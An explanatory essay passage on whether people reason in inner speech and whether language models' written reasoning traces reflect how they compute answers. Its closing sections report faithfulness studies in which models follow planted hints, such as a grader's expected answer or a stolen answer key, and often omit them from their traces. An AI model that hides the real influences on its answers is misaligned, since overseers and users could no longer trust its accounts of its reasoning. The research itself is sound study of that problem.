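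When participants looked for the rule behind a pair of number lists, the language network was only slightly more active than when they applied a rule they already knew. Its response to sentences was more than four times as large. For deduction, the researchers compared easy arguments with harder ones like this:

- If the block is large, then it is not yellow.
- The block is yellow.
- So the block is not large.

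The language network was about as active as when people read ordinary sentences, since participants had to read the arguments. It was no more active for the harder arguments than for the easy ones, although people were slower and less accurate on the harder ones. Other areas at the front and top of the brain were more active for the harder arguments.

This counts against the idea that people reach the conclusion from these premises by working on English sentences, because the language network should then be more active during harder steps. But comparing hard and easy arguments can't reveal activity common to both, such as any that comes from silently repeating the premises equally often in each case. The result for number lists is less open to this objection, because the network's activity during rule-finding was low overall, at or below its level when people read made-up words.

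The scans also test Kompa's view that thoughts with grammatical structure use the speech production system at least as far as the lemma. If solving a hard logical problem involves such thoughts, the language network should have been more active. Kompa could reply that this kind of logical reasoning lacks grammatical structure, but then her account wouldn't cover much of what philosophers call reasoning.

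In 2024, Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson used findings like these to argue in *Nature* that language is mainly a tool for communication, not thought. They pointed out that people with severe aphasia can reason, and that the language network shows little activity while people do arithmetic or read computer code. Some people with intellectual disabilities speak fluently, which suggests that language isn't enough for reasoning either. They also argued that languages have features that make communication efficient, such as short words for things people often mention. Fedorenko told Scientific American that researchers have to give severely aphasic patients all their instructions without words.

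One criticism of Fedorenko's method is that it defines language too narrowly. In a 2025 reply to a related review by Fedorenko, Linda Drijvers, Steven Small and Jeremy Skipper argued that language uses much more of the brain than the areas her method picks out. If they are right, a lack of activity in those areas doesn't show that language plays no part. Fedorenko can answer that the other areas do many things besides language, so activity in them isn't good evidence that someone is using words.

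As Vicente and Martinez Manrique note, people could use language for other things even if it evolved for communication. Children count on their fingers, for example, though fingers didn't evolve for counting. So the claim about efficient communication bears only weakly on whether people reason in words, while the evidence from patients and scans bears on it directly.

### Keeping people from talking to themselves

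Experiments on healthy people can test inner speech more directly. In a method called articulatory suppression, people repeat a word such as "the" aloud during a task so that they can't easily talk to themselves. Good experiments also include an equally demanding distraction without words, such as tapping a rhythm.

The results vary a good deal by task. Johanne Nedergaard, Mikkel Wallentin and Gary Lupyan reviewed 101 such studies in 2023 and concluded that inner speech probably helps people remember or classify things that have familiar names, remind themselves what to do next, and keep track of mental arithmetic. They found less evidence that it helps with problems that depend on visual detail or with working out what others think.

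Inner speech helps people switch between tasks, for example. In 2003, Michael Emerson and Akira Miyake had people alternate between adding and subtracting down a list of numbers. Suppressing inner speech slowed the switches, but tapping a foot did not. The effect was larger when nothing on the page showed which operation came next. People seem to say "plus" and "minus" to themselves as reminders. Baldo and colleagues report that suppression also disrupts card sorting and similar problems in healthy people, much more than tapping does.

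The effect of suppression depends on how someone does the task. Michael Frank and David Barner studied children in India who had learned to calculate by imagining an abacus. Hearing and repeating speech while they calculated disrupted these children relatively little, and less than it disrupted people without the training. So even when most people use words for a kind of reasoning, someone with another method may not need them.

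Kean and colleagues are sceptical of suppression studies because many lack a control task known to be equally hard, and because repeating syllables mainly occupies areas for producing and hearing speech sounds, not the network for words and grammar. This is a fair objection to using such studies to show that people reason in grammatical sentences, but it also limits what the brain scans can show. Someone who keeps a number in mind by reciting "six" may rely mostly on the speech-sound areas, and her language network could stay fairly quiet.

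### People who report little inner speech

Some people say they have no inner voice. In 2024, Nedergaard and Lupyan proposed calling this "anendophasia". They used a questionnaire to select 46 adults who reported little inner speech and 47 who reported a lot, and gave both groups four tasks.

| Task | Result for people reporting little inner speech |
|---|---|
| Remembering short lists of words | Worse |
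| Judging whether the names of two pictures rhyme | Worse |
| Switching between adding and subtracting | No clear difference |
| Judging whether two animal silhouettes are the same | No clear difference |

The differences appeared on tasks where the sound of words was most useful, and they disappeared among participants who said they had talked aloud during those tasks. The result for switching between tasks is more surprising, since suppressing inner speech makes switching harder for people in general. Some participants with little inner speech used other reminders, such as tapping a different finger for each operation.

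None of the four tasks required much reasoning, so the study doesn't show that people without inner speech reason as well as others. It also may not have included anyone without inner speech. The participants had low scores on a questionnaire, but a low score doesn't mean that someone never talks silently, and people may misjudge how often they do. In a 2025 commentary, Lind asked whether anyone has no inner voice. Such people probably exist, but present methods aren't good enough to identify them. Rhyme tasks alone aren't enough either, because people can sometimes judge a rhyme from spelling, as Alderson-Day and Fernyhough note of such tasks in general.

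### Thoughts that seem to have no words

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt tries to get better reports than questionnaires provide. In his method, Descriptive Experience Sampling, a person carries a beeper that sounds at random times. She notes what she was experiencing just before each beep, and within a day an interviewer helps her describe it without suggesting an answer. People get better at noticing and describing their experience with practice.

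Some people report what Hurlburt calls unsymbolized thinking. In one of his examples, a woman is wondering whether a friend will arrive in his car or his truck. She is sure that she is wondering this, but she experiences no words or images of it. In 2008, Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt sampled ten moments from each of 30 students and found unsymbolized thinking in 22 per cent of the moments, compared with 26 per cent for inner speech.

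If these reports are accurate, people often have definite thoughts without an inner voice. They don't show that people *reason* this way, because wondering about a truck isn't inference, and a single moment is usually too short to include both premises and a conclusion. The reports may also be wrong, as reports about one's own mind often are. A person might have forgotten a faint word by the time she wrote her notes.

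Vicente, Martínez-Manrique and Jorba have suggested that unsymbolized thinking is closely related to inner speech. When someone prepares to say something, her brain predicts what the words will mean and how they will sound. On their proposal, she sometimes abandons the inner utterance before it acquires a sound and experiences only the predicted meaning. This would explain why such a thought can be as definite as a sentence even though no words come to mind.

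If they are right, unsymbolized thinking is evidence that people can think without an inner voice, but not that they can think without language. A defender of the report view can accept most of their account and add that the meaning was there before speech production began. Brain scans could help to decide between the two views. Activity in the language network just before people report unsymbolized thoughts would favour the idea of abandoned speech, and finding that the network is usually inactive then would count against it.

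### Unnecessary words can still be steps

The evidence is strong that some reasoning doesn't need inner sentences. S.A. and G.S. could find rules and complete patterns, and S.A. could work out the causes of events. It is less clear whether *all* reasoning can do without words. Nobody has shown that a person could follow a long legal argument, or discover a proof about prime numbers, without words or other symbols. But the experiments haven't established that any particular kind of reasoning requires words, and Baldo and colleagues say only that language supports reasoning.

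Neither result would refute the constitutive view. Suppose Gustave, the child who adds 7 to 25 by silently counting on, later learns to use an imaginary abacus. He can now get 32 without words, but that doesn't show that he wasn't adding in words before, or that he isn't doing so when he goes back to counting.

S.A. could find the rule behind a list of numbers without sentences. Someone else might find it by telling herself "the last number goes to the front", and his success doesn't show what those words do in her. A task can also engage the language network without requiring it. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that the network responded when healthy people judged what was happening in pictures, yet S.A. and P.R. could do the task despite severe damage to the network.

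That finding doesn't show that the healthy participants were judging in words. Their language network might have responded only because pictures of familiar events bring words to mind. Kean and colleagues suggest that words, like digits and diagrams, help people mainly by storing the intermediate results of thinking done in another form. This aid view fits the evidence from patients and scans well, but so does the claim that healthy people do some steps in words that others do differently.

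To refute the constitutive view, researchers would have to study people while they talk themselves through a problem, and show that the words are never themselves judgements or steps in the reasoning. Altering the words, as in the tests described earlier, comes closer to this than removing them, but a quick translation into another medium could still produce the same behaviour.

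## What do thinking tokens do when a language model computes an answer?

When someone says "260" to herself and ends up with 368, nobody can look inside the calculation to see whether she used the word itself or a quick translation of it. A language model's calculation consists of numbers in a computer's memory, so researchers can record all of them, change the text or the numbers partway through, and let the model continue. The numbers are often hard to interpret, but researchers know how the text enters the calculation because engineers designed that part.

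### Writing one token at a time

Suppose a user asks a reasoning model whether 27 × 14 is more than 370. The software splits the question into tokens and then repeats the following cycle:

1. The network reads the whole sequence so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. This is one forward pass.
2. The software picks a token, usually at random but in line with those probabilities.
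3. It adds the token to the end of the sequence, and the next pass begins.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the cycle as a formula:

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

S(k) is the sequence after k cycles, and S(0) is the user's question. M is the model, including the choice of a token, and ⊕ appends the new token to the sequence. If each word or number is one token, S(4) might be the question followed by "27 times 10 is". M(S(4)) is then probably "270", and S(5) is the question followed by "27 times 10 is 270".

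The model writes its final answer by the same process as its thinking tokens. Armin Ronacher's *What Is Reasoning* (2026) describes how GPT-OSS, an open model, produces one special marker before its reasoning and another before its answer, which the software uses to choose what to show the user. Ordinary text follows each marker. Training rewards the two parts differently. The answer has to be correct and readable, but when a training method rewards only the answer, as some do, the thinking tokens can be anything that leads to a good one.

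### Why writing extends the calculation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks made of stacked layers. At each token's position, a layer takes a list of numbers, called activations, from the layer below. It combines them with information from earlier positions, using a mechanism called attention, and passes the result up. The network uses the top layer's output to predict the next token.

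A layer can do a lot of work at once because it processes every position in parallel. But a step that needs the result of another step usually has to wait for a later layer. A network with 60 layers can therefore do only about 60 such steps in sequence, no matter how hard the question is.

Writing out intermediate results lets a language model apply more layers of computation to a problem. Attention only passes information from lower layers to higher ones, so the network can't send a result from its top layer back to the bottom within a pass. It can do this by writing the result as a token. Once an intermediate result such as "270" is in the sequence, the next pass starts with it at the bottom layer and can use every layer for the rest of the sum.

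Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what difference thinking tokens make in principle. Suppose someone repeatedly swaps two of five cups, and a model has to say where each cup ends up. If a widely believed conjecture about computation is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this in a single pass for shuffles of every length. The task becomes easy if the model can write down the order of the cups after each swap, because each pass then only has to apply one swap to the last order written.

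Their general result, as *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises it, is that transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P if the number of steps they may write can grow as a polynomial of the input's length, such as its square or cube. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Computer scientists often treat P as a rough definition of what computers can solve in practice.

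This is a strong reason to expect written tokens to help a model solve long problems. However, the result shows what a transformer could do with suitable settings, which training may not produce. It also concerns inputs of unlimited length, so a large model may well get 27 × 14 in one pass. Nor does the result establish what the written tokens mean, since the notes about the cups would help just as much if they were written in a private code.

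### Tokens as state

Levy and colleagues propose thinking of the tokens as the *state* of a calculation, which is whatever a process needs to continue from where it is. In their analogy, you are in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds you forget everything that has happened since you came in. In each interval you can read the board and add one word.

You would probably write down intermediate results. You might do several calculations in your head and write down only the last one, or use abbreviations only you understand, so a person watching through the window could easily misread the board. Levy and colleagues compare the model to you, and the limited work it can do in each pass to the ten seconds. Someone who silently repeats "six" while doing 29 × 7 can usually also remember that she has just multiplied nine by seven, but the model has only what is on the board.

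They illustrate the idea with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and come up in counting problems. After the first, each number depends on all the earlier ones:

C(n) = C(0)·C(n−1) + C(1)·C(n−2) + … + C(n−1)·C(0)

To get 42, for instance, you calculate 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A simple function could read the numbers so far, work out the next one and add it to the list. Its "trace" would be 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The function needed every number in that list, but the list contains none of the multiplying and adding. Levy and colleagues think it would be odd to call "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" an explanation of how the function reached 42. A different function could work out two numbers in each cycle and write only the second, so its trace would be 1, 5, 42.

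In another version, the function adds 10 to every number it writes, so its trace is 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. In each cycle it subtracts 10 from the numbers on the list, calculates as before, and adds 10 to the result. At the end it subtracts 10 from 52 and returns 42. The answer is correct, but the "15" in the trace stands for 5, so a reader who takes it to mean fifteen has misunderstood it.

As the first function's trace shows, every language model has to do some computation to produce each token, and the token is at most the result. The version with 10 added shows only that a trace could use a code. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human text in which "270" means 270, so using a code would take extra work and go against nearly everything they have learned. Levy and colleagues raise the possibility of a code and leave the question open. Experiments can help answer it. If changing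 "270" to "260" in a trace leads the model to 368, the model is at least adding these numbers the way a reader would expect.

### What the earlier positions hold

On each pass, attention gives the newest position access to the activations at all the earlier ones, so the pass doesn't begin with only the text, although the phrase "state over tokens" can suggest that it does. The software usually stores what attention needs from those positions in a key-value cache so that the network doesn't have to calculate it again. Levy and colleagues correctly point out that the network could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens. But the activations at "270" reflect the question and everything else the network has extracted from the text up to that point, which is far more than three digits. It is as if, each time you read a word on the whiteboard, you immediately had all the thoughts you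 had when you first reached it. The board would still determine everything you do, but a person at the window couldn't see those thoughts.

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, looked for some of this extra information. They took reasoning traces from three open models and had GPT-5 label each stretch of text with one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula, making a deduction or doing arithmetic. They then tried to identify the operation from the model's activations. For Qwen3-8B they scored 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the best method that used only the words scored 0.85. The same word had different activations depending on the operation it belonged to. When the researchers blocked attention to the earlier reasoning, the activations at the start of the next step changed.

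The labels are rough, since GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human annotators on only 64 of 84 sampled stretches. To test whether the model uses the extra information, researchers have to change the activations without changing the text, which the comparison with the words alone doesn't do.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) told Claude, Anthropic's model, that somebody might have planted a thought in its activations, and asked what it noticed. They added a pattern associated with the word "lightning" to the activations at the positions of the user's message. The text stayed the same, but Claude reported lightning in its answer. With other concepts, it named the right one in most trials. Later passes can therefore use information at earlier positions that isn't in the words. In normal use, though, the words and the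 model together determine the activations at those positions.

### Which steps change the answer

A model that can use its written steps may not use all of them. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much each step in the traces of open reasoning models affects the answer. They cut the trace off after a step, added "The final result is", and recorded how much probability the model gave to the answer it had reached with the full trace. Then they repeated this with small random changes to the numbers in the step. If the probability stayed the same, the step made little difference.

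A step may make little difference just because other steps already contain the same information. The researchers therefore ran the comparison a second time with the numbers in all the *earlier* steps altered too. Their score is the average of the two differences, ignoring whether they are positive or negative:

score = ½ (|difference with earlier steps intact| + |difference with earlier steps altered|)

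Suppose a model calculates that 27 × 14 is 378 and then checks the answer by adding 280 and 98. If the earlier steps are intact, it might give 378 a probability of 0.98 after the correct check and 0.97 after an altered one. If the earlier steps are altered, those probabilities might be 0.60 and 0.10. The score is the average of the two differences, 0.01 and 0.50, or about 0.26. The model didn't need the check here, but the check could have corrected the answer if the earlier steps had been wrong. If altering the check had barely changed the probability in either case, the score would be close to zero.

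Many real steps scored close to zero. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, nearly 60 per cent of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote scored 0.005 or less. The figure was about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. On harder competition problems, only 6.4 per cent of a smaller model's steps scored above 0.3. Low-scoring steps were mostly intermediate calculations, but they also included some passages in which a model seems to stop and check its work. Zhao and colleagues call such steps "decorative".

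That word is too strong. The method records the answer the model would give immediately after a step. Early in a long problem, the model may be unable to give the right answer whatever the step contains, so the step gets a low score even if everything later depends on it. This may partly explain why later steps scored higher on average.

Zhao and colleagues also removed steps from finished traces and asked the models for an answer. Removing the lowest-scoring half did little harm, while removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered accuracy. But if you delete "27 times 10 is 270" and leave "270 plus 108 is 378", the model can still read off the answer, even though it may have needed the deleted step to write the one that remains.

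Their training experiment is more convincing, because there the model had to write the traces itself. After training on 300 shortened traces, Nemotron3-Nano-30B still got 88 per cent of a sample of MATH problems right, while its average trace fell from 732 tokens to 488. That is a reduction of a third, though they report it as 66 per cent. On easier school problems, its traces also got shorter and its accuracy rose from 76 to 87 per cent, so at least some of what the model had been writing was unnecessary.

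A model's activations at a step seem to influence whether it uses that step. Zhao and colleagues took the average difference between activations at high-scoring and low-scoring steps as a direction. They then gave a model steps containing errors that hadn't affected its answer. Adding the direction to the activations at those steps changed a right answer to a wrong one in 55 per cent of cases for one model, compared with 4 per cent for a random direction. Subtracting it could also make the model ignore an error that had misled it, though random directions did this fairly often too. Adding the direction didn't change the text of the step, so we can't tell from the text whether a step will affect the answer.

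In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Paul Bogdan, Uzay Macar, Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy used a method that also captures a sentence's effects on later steps. They had a model continue its trace 100 times from a given sentence, and compared the final answers with those it reached after writing a sentence with a different meaning at that point. The sentences with the largest effects usually set out a plan or went back on an earlier idea.

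In one of their examples, the model has to work out how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and loses its leading zero, so the answer is 19. The model's reasoning was leading to 20 until it proposed converting the number to decimal and checking. That proposal contains no part of the answer, so a method that makes the model answer immediately afterward could easily miss how much the proposal matters.

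How much the steps matter also depends on how hard the problem is for the model. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues gave models addition problems and compared their answers with and without written reasoning. The easier the problem and the larger the model, the more often the two answers were the same. We'd expect this if written tokens mainly extend a calculation that is too long for one pass through the model. When one pass is enough, the model doesn't need the steps, though it can still write them out.

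Zhao and colleagues found that larger models tended to write fewer low-scoring steps. This needn't conflict with the earlier finding, because the two studies measured different things. A model may be able to solve a problem without a trace and still follow the numbers in a trace when it has one. Similarly, a person who could work out 27 × 14 by imagining an abacus may still rely on the words when doing it in words.

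### Dots instead of words

If extra tokens help because they give the network more passes, their meaning may not matter. In a 2024 paper, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers to produce rows of dots before answering. With the dots, the transformers could solve two difficult artificial tasks that they couldn't solve when they answered immediately. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* quotes Merrill's conclusion that a chain of thought isn't guaranteed to be meaningful.

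Each dot adds a position where the network can do more computation in parallel. This helps with a task like finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, where the network can check many combinations at the same time. It wouldn't help much with following a long shuffle of cups, where each step needs the result of the previous one. The dots can't carry that result from the top layer back to the bottom, because the network receives the same dot whatever it has just worked out. Informative tokens like "270" can carry results back, so they allow more steps in sequence as well as more parallel work.

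Pfau and colleagues also found that the transformers learned to use dots only with very specific training. In 2023, Lanham's group replaced an ordinary model's written reasoning with dots, and the model did no better than with no reasoning at all. More recent models may be different. At the end of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt reported that when Claude Opus 4.5 and some other new models answer mathematics problems without written steps, they do somewhat better if the prompt includes filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 300.

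Quanta Magazine reports that in 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct reasoning traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Kambhampati compares thinking tokens to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the words hardly matter as long as they help you remember something useful.

This comparison may fit some traces, but it doesn't fit a case in which a model answers 368 because somebody changed "270" to "260", since the particular number determined the mistake. The experiments with dots and irrelevant traces show that a model can learn to benefit from text unrelated to the problem, but they don't show that the content of a relevant trace has no effect on the answer.

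### Reasoning without choosing a word

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits of information, whereas the activations at a single position consist of thousands of numbers. Some researchers have therefore tried to let models continue a calculation without turning it into words, which they call latent reasoning.

The best-known early attempt is Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024. After each pass, Coconut feeds the top layer's activations directly back in as the next input, without first choosing a token. Hao's group trained GPT-2, a small and already old model, to do this. It solved 97 per cent of a set of logical planning problems, compared with 78 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning. On school mathematics it did worse, solving 34 per cent of problems compared with 43 per cent. The group suggested that such an input could keep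 several possible next steps open at once, whereas a written token commits the model to one.

*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models do this with soft thinking, a related method that needs no extra training. Instead of one token, the next pass receives a mixture of likely tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives "270" a probability of 0.9 and "27" a probability of 0.1, the input is 90% "270" and 10% "27".

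On eight benchmarks, three 32-billion-parameter models scored lower on average with soft thinking than with ordinary token sampling. For the weakest of the three, the average fell from 78.5 to 72.1. To find out why, Wu and colleagues examined nearly a million steps from one model. Its next prediction after a mixture of tokens was almost the same as after the most likely token alone, and usually very different from its prediction after the second most likely token.

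They also gave the model mixtures of 60 per cent one token and 40 per cent another, and examined which continuations each layer was predicting. Both continuations were present in the first two or three layers, but the first then took over and the second faded. So the model received more information than one word carries, but discarded most of the extra before making its next prediction. Wu and colleagues improved the results by adding randomness to the mixture, in some cases beyond those with ordinary tokens.

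These models had learned to read one token at a time, so it isn't surprising that they treated a mixture of tokens as if it were only the token with the most weight. The result is evidence against the idea that existing models reason in parallel once they no longer have to choose words. It is weaker evidence about models like Coconut, which learned to use continuous inputs from the start of their training in latent reasoning.

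### Words the model could say but hasn't

A model can do some reasoning silently without a new method of input. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it has to get from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight. It can do both in a single pass, even though the word "spider" isn't in the question or the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues developed a way of finding such unspoken steps, which they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they estimate how a small change in the activations would affect what the model says then or later, and average this over a thousand ordinary texts. The result is a matrix, J. The researchers multiply a set of activations, h, by J and treat the product as if it came from the top layer, where another matrix, W, gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

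scores = W · norm(J · h)

Here "norm" is a standard rescaling. The highest-scoring tokens are those that these activations would tend to make the model say in *some* context, even if not in this one. Roughly, the J-space consists of patterns made from a small number of these tokens. In the network's middle layers, about 25 are typically active at a time, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

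In the web example, "spider" appears in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. They repeated this on 50 questions of the same kind. Swapping in another concept from the same category produced the corresponding answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The model seems to use "spider" to find the number of legs. Swapping the concept "spider" for "ant" took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers. If the pattern for "ant" simply contained some of the pattern for "6", so that the swap inserted the answer directly, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

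In these inferences, the unspoken words in the J-space do more than reflect reasoning in the other nine-tenths of the activations. To test this, the researchers identified the model's representation of the unspoken concept without using the lens, and divided it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the part inside changed the answer as intended on 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the rest, which was much larger, did so on 28 per cent, and on only 6 per cent when the researchers also held the relevant J-space patterns fixed.

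The lens also helps illustrate the limits of a single pass. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything, 21 reached the top of the ranking first, followed by 42 in later layers and the answer, 49, near the end of the network. Each result depends on the one before it and takes up some of the layers, so a calculation with enough steps would run out of layers.

Much of what a model does doesn't seem to depend on the J-space. The researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, Claude said French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it went on in fluent Spanish.

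Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of this research, compares the J-space with the way some people think in words without saying them aloud. The method guarantees part of this resemblance. The lens can find only patterns that correspond to single tokens, so whatever it finds will look like a word. Gurnee and colleagues accept that a model's silent reasoning may also involve concepts that no single token names, and relations between concepts that a list of words can't show. They also suggest that words might really be special for a language model, because producing them is the only thing it can do.

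These are Anthropic's findings about its own models, whose internal workings outsiders can't examine. Outsiders can try the method on other models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open one.

The researchers also tested a model without most of its J-space. At each position, they removed the ten strongest patterns, except those for tokens the model was likely to say next. At the highest setting, the model could still classify the mood of a text or answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it got almost none of the two-step questions right. The effect on school mathematics problems was in between. The model did much worse on them when it had to answer directly, but its performance dropped considerably less when it could write out its steps first.

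Gurnee and colleagues take this to mean that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to keep in the J-space. That is probably part of the explanation, but writing also divides a problem into smaller ones, and a forward pass that only has to add 270 and 108 may not need an unwritten intermediate step.

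## Does a model's trace say how the answer was reached?

People can read a model's trace far more easily than its activations, so anyone who wants to know how the model reached an answer usually starts with the trace. A faithful trace correctly represents the process that produced the answer, but researchers trying to measure faithfulness have measured several different things.

Suppose a user asks whether 27 × 14 is more than 370 and adds that her teacher thinks it is. The model writes that ten 27s are 270, that four more are 108 and that the total is 378. It checks this by adding 280 and 98, and answers "yes". This trace could mislead a reader in four ways:

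- The teacher's opinion may have settled the answer, although the trace doesn't mention it.
- The check may have made no difference.
- A step may be wrong. If the model writes that four 27s are 118 and still arrives at 378, the trace isn't a valid derivation of its answer.
- "270" may not represent 270 in the model's later computation.

A trace can contain a valid derivation without showing how the model reached its answer. A model that copies out a textbook proof produces a valid derivation even if it chose its answer to agree with the teacher. Zhao and colleagues tested single steps and found that many had almost no effect on the answer. Such tests could show that the proof didn't affect the model's answer, but not that the model chose it to agree with the teacher.

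### Planted hints

To find out whether a trace omits something that influenced the answer, researchers need to know what the influence was, so they usually introduce one themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and they check whether the trace mentions the hint.

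Miles Turpin and colleagues used this method in 2023, before there were reasoning models. In one version, they gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but gave other reasons in their written explanations. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer.

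*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with twelve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions with and without hints. Five kinds of hint added text to the question, and together they changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each trace openly relied on the hint.

| Hint | Answers changed | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
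| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A metadata tag gives this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this option from the answer key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these traces overall, with rates ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge it more often. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 74.8 per cent of its traces, almost twice the rate Chen's group had found. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge had a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that DeepSeek may have updated the model.

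These percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young also used a second method, which searched for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. For the professor's opinion, this method gave an acknowledgement rate of 97.3 per cent instead of 53.9. A model can mention the professor and then present its answer as the result of its own working. This is an omission if the reader wants to know that the hint decided the answer, and not just that it was there.

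The method also counts every switch to the suggested option as an effect of the hint, but a model may switch between two nearly tied options by chance. In a sixth condition, Young only moved the target option to the top of the list, and 186 answers switched to it. If about that many switches happen by chance, they could make up only about 6% of the 3,232 switches for the stolen answer key, but more than a quarter of the 650 for the earlier conversation. The hint would have had no influence on those answers for the trace to mention, so the low figure for the earlier conversation is weaker evidence that traces leave out real influences than it seems.

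Even so, the models left out many influences that clearly existed, and they may leave out some kinds more than others. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, solving logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent.

Anyone who reads only the final answer learns even less. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which these models followed a misleading hint. In 55.4 per cent, words connected with the hint appeared in the trace but not in the answer. In 11.8 per cent, they appeared in neither. The models may leave the hint out of their answers because the user asked for one of four options, and training rewards them for answering the question, not for listing what influenced them. They need not be holding anything back, although the title suggests they are.

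### Leaving something out and getting it wrong

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argue that researchers have mistaken incomplete traces for unfaithful ones. On their view, a network's computation involves so many factors at once that no sequence of sentences could report them all, so a trace that omits the professor may still describe other parts of the process correctly.

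They support this with a measure they call faithful@k. They generate many traces for the same hinted question, keep the *n* traces that end in the hinted answer, and count the number *c* that mention the hint. The measure is the chance that at least one of *k* traces drawn from these mentions it:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. With the professor's hint, one small model reached nearly 90 per cent at *k* = 16. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that the model's reasoning involves the hint every time, even though the hint appears in its trace only sometimes.

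The measure can give a high score even when few traces mention the hint. If 4 traces out of 32 mention it, faithful@1 is 12.5 per cent but faithful@16 is about 95 per cent. A user normally sees one trace, and seven times out of eight it wouldn't mention the professor. Zaman and Srivastava reply that scores for the other hints they tried barely rose with *k* in the smaller models, which they wouldn't expect if mentions were a matter of luck. But the same pattern would appear if those models mentioned the professor occasionally and the other hints almost never.

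Their other experiment is stronger. They wanted to know whether a trace that doesn't mention the hint can still carry its influence. Let *x* be the question and *x′* the question with the hint, and let *t* and *t′* be the traces the model writes for each. They measured *p*, the probability the model gives to the hinted option, for different combinations of question and trace:

- direct effect = average of p(x′, t) − p(x, t)
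- indirect effect = average of p(x, t′) − p(x, t)

Suppose the model gives the hinted option a probability of 0.1 when it has the plain question and the trace it wrote for that question. Adding the hint but keeping that trace might raise the probability to 0.3, a direct effect of 0.2. Keeping the plain question but using the trace it wrote with the hint might raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.5, an indirect effect of 0.4. The hint would then have more influence through the trace than directly.

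With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. So these traces helped to produce the answers, rather than just justifying answers the models had already reached. The results were less uniform for two larger models, one of which had some negative indirect effects.

This is a good reply to the claim that traces are mere rationalisation, but it gives readers little reassurance. A juror who dislikes the defendant may talk herself into a guilty verdict with arguments she would otherwise have rejected. The arguments do lead her to the verdict, but someone who hears them won't learn about her dislike. Traces like these can pass a test of whether the steps affected the answer, but they don't show why the model took those steps and not others.

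Zaman and Srivastava also admit that the model they used to detect mentions of the hint did so poorly. Of the traces it flagged, 36 per cent mentioned the hint, and it found only 31 per cent of all the traces that mentioned it. When they repeated two of their other tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words, the results held up.

### Explaining a sum afterwards

In these experiments, the model wrote the trace before it answered. A model can also answer first and explain its answer when asked, as in the best-known example of a false explanation.

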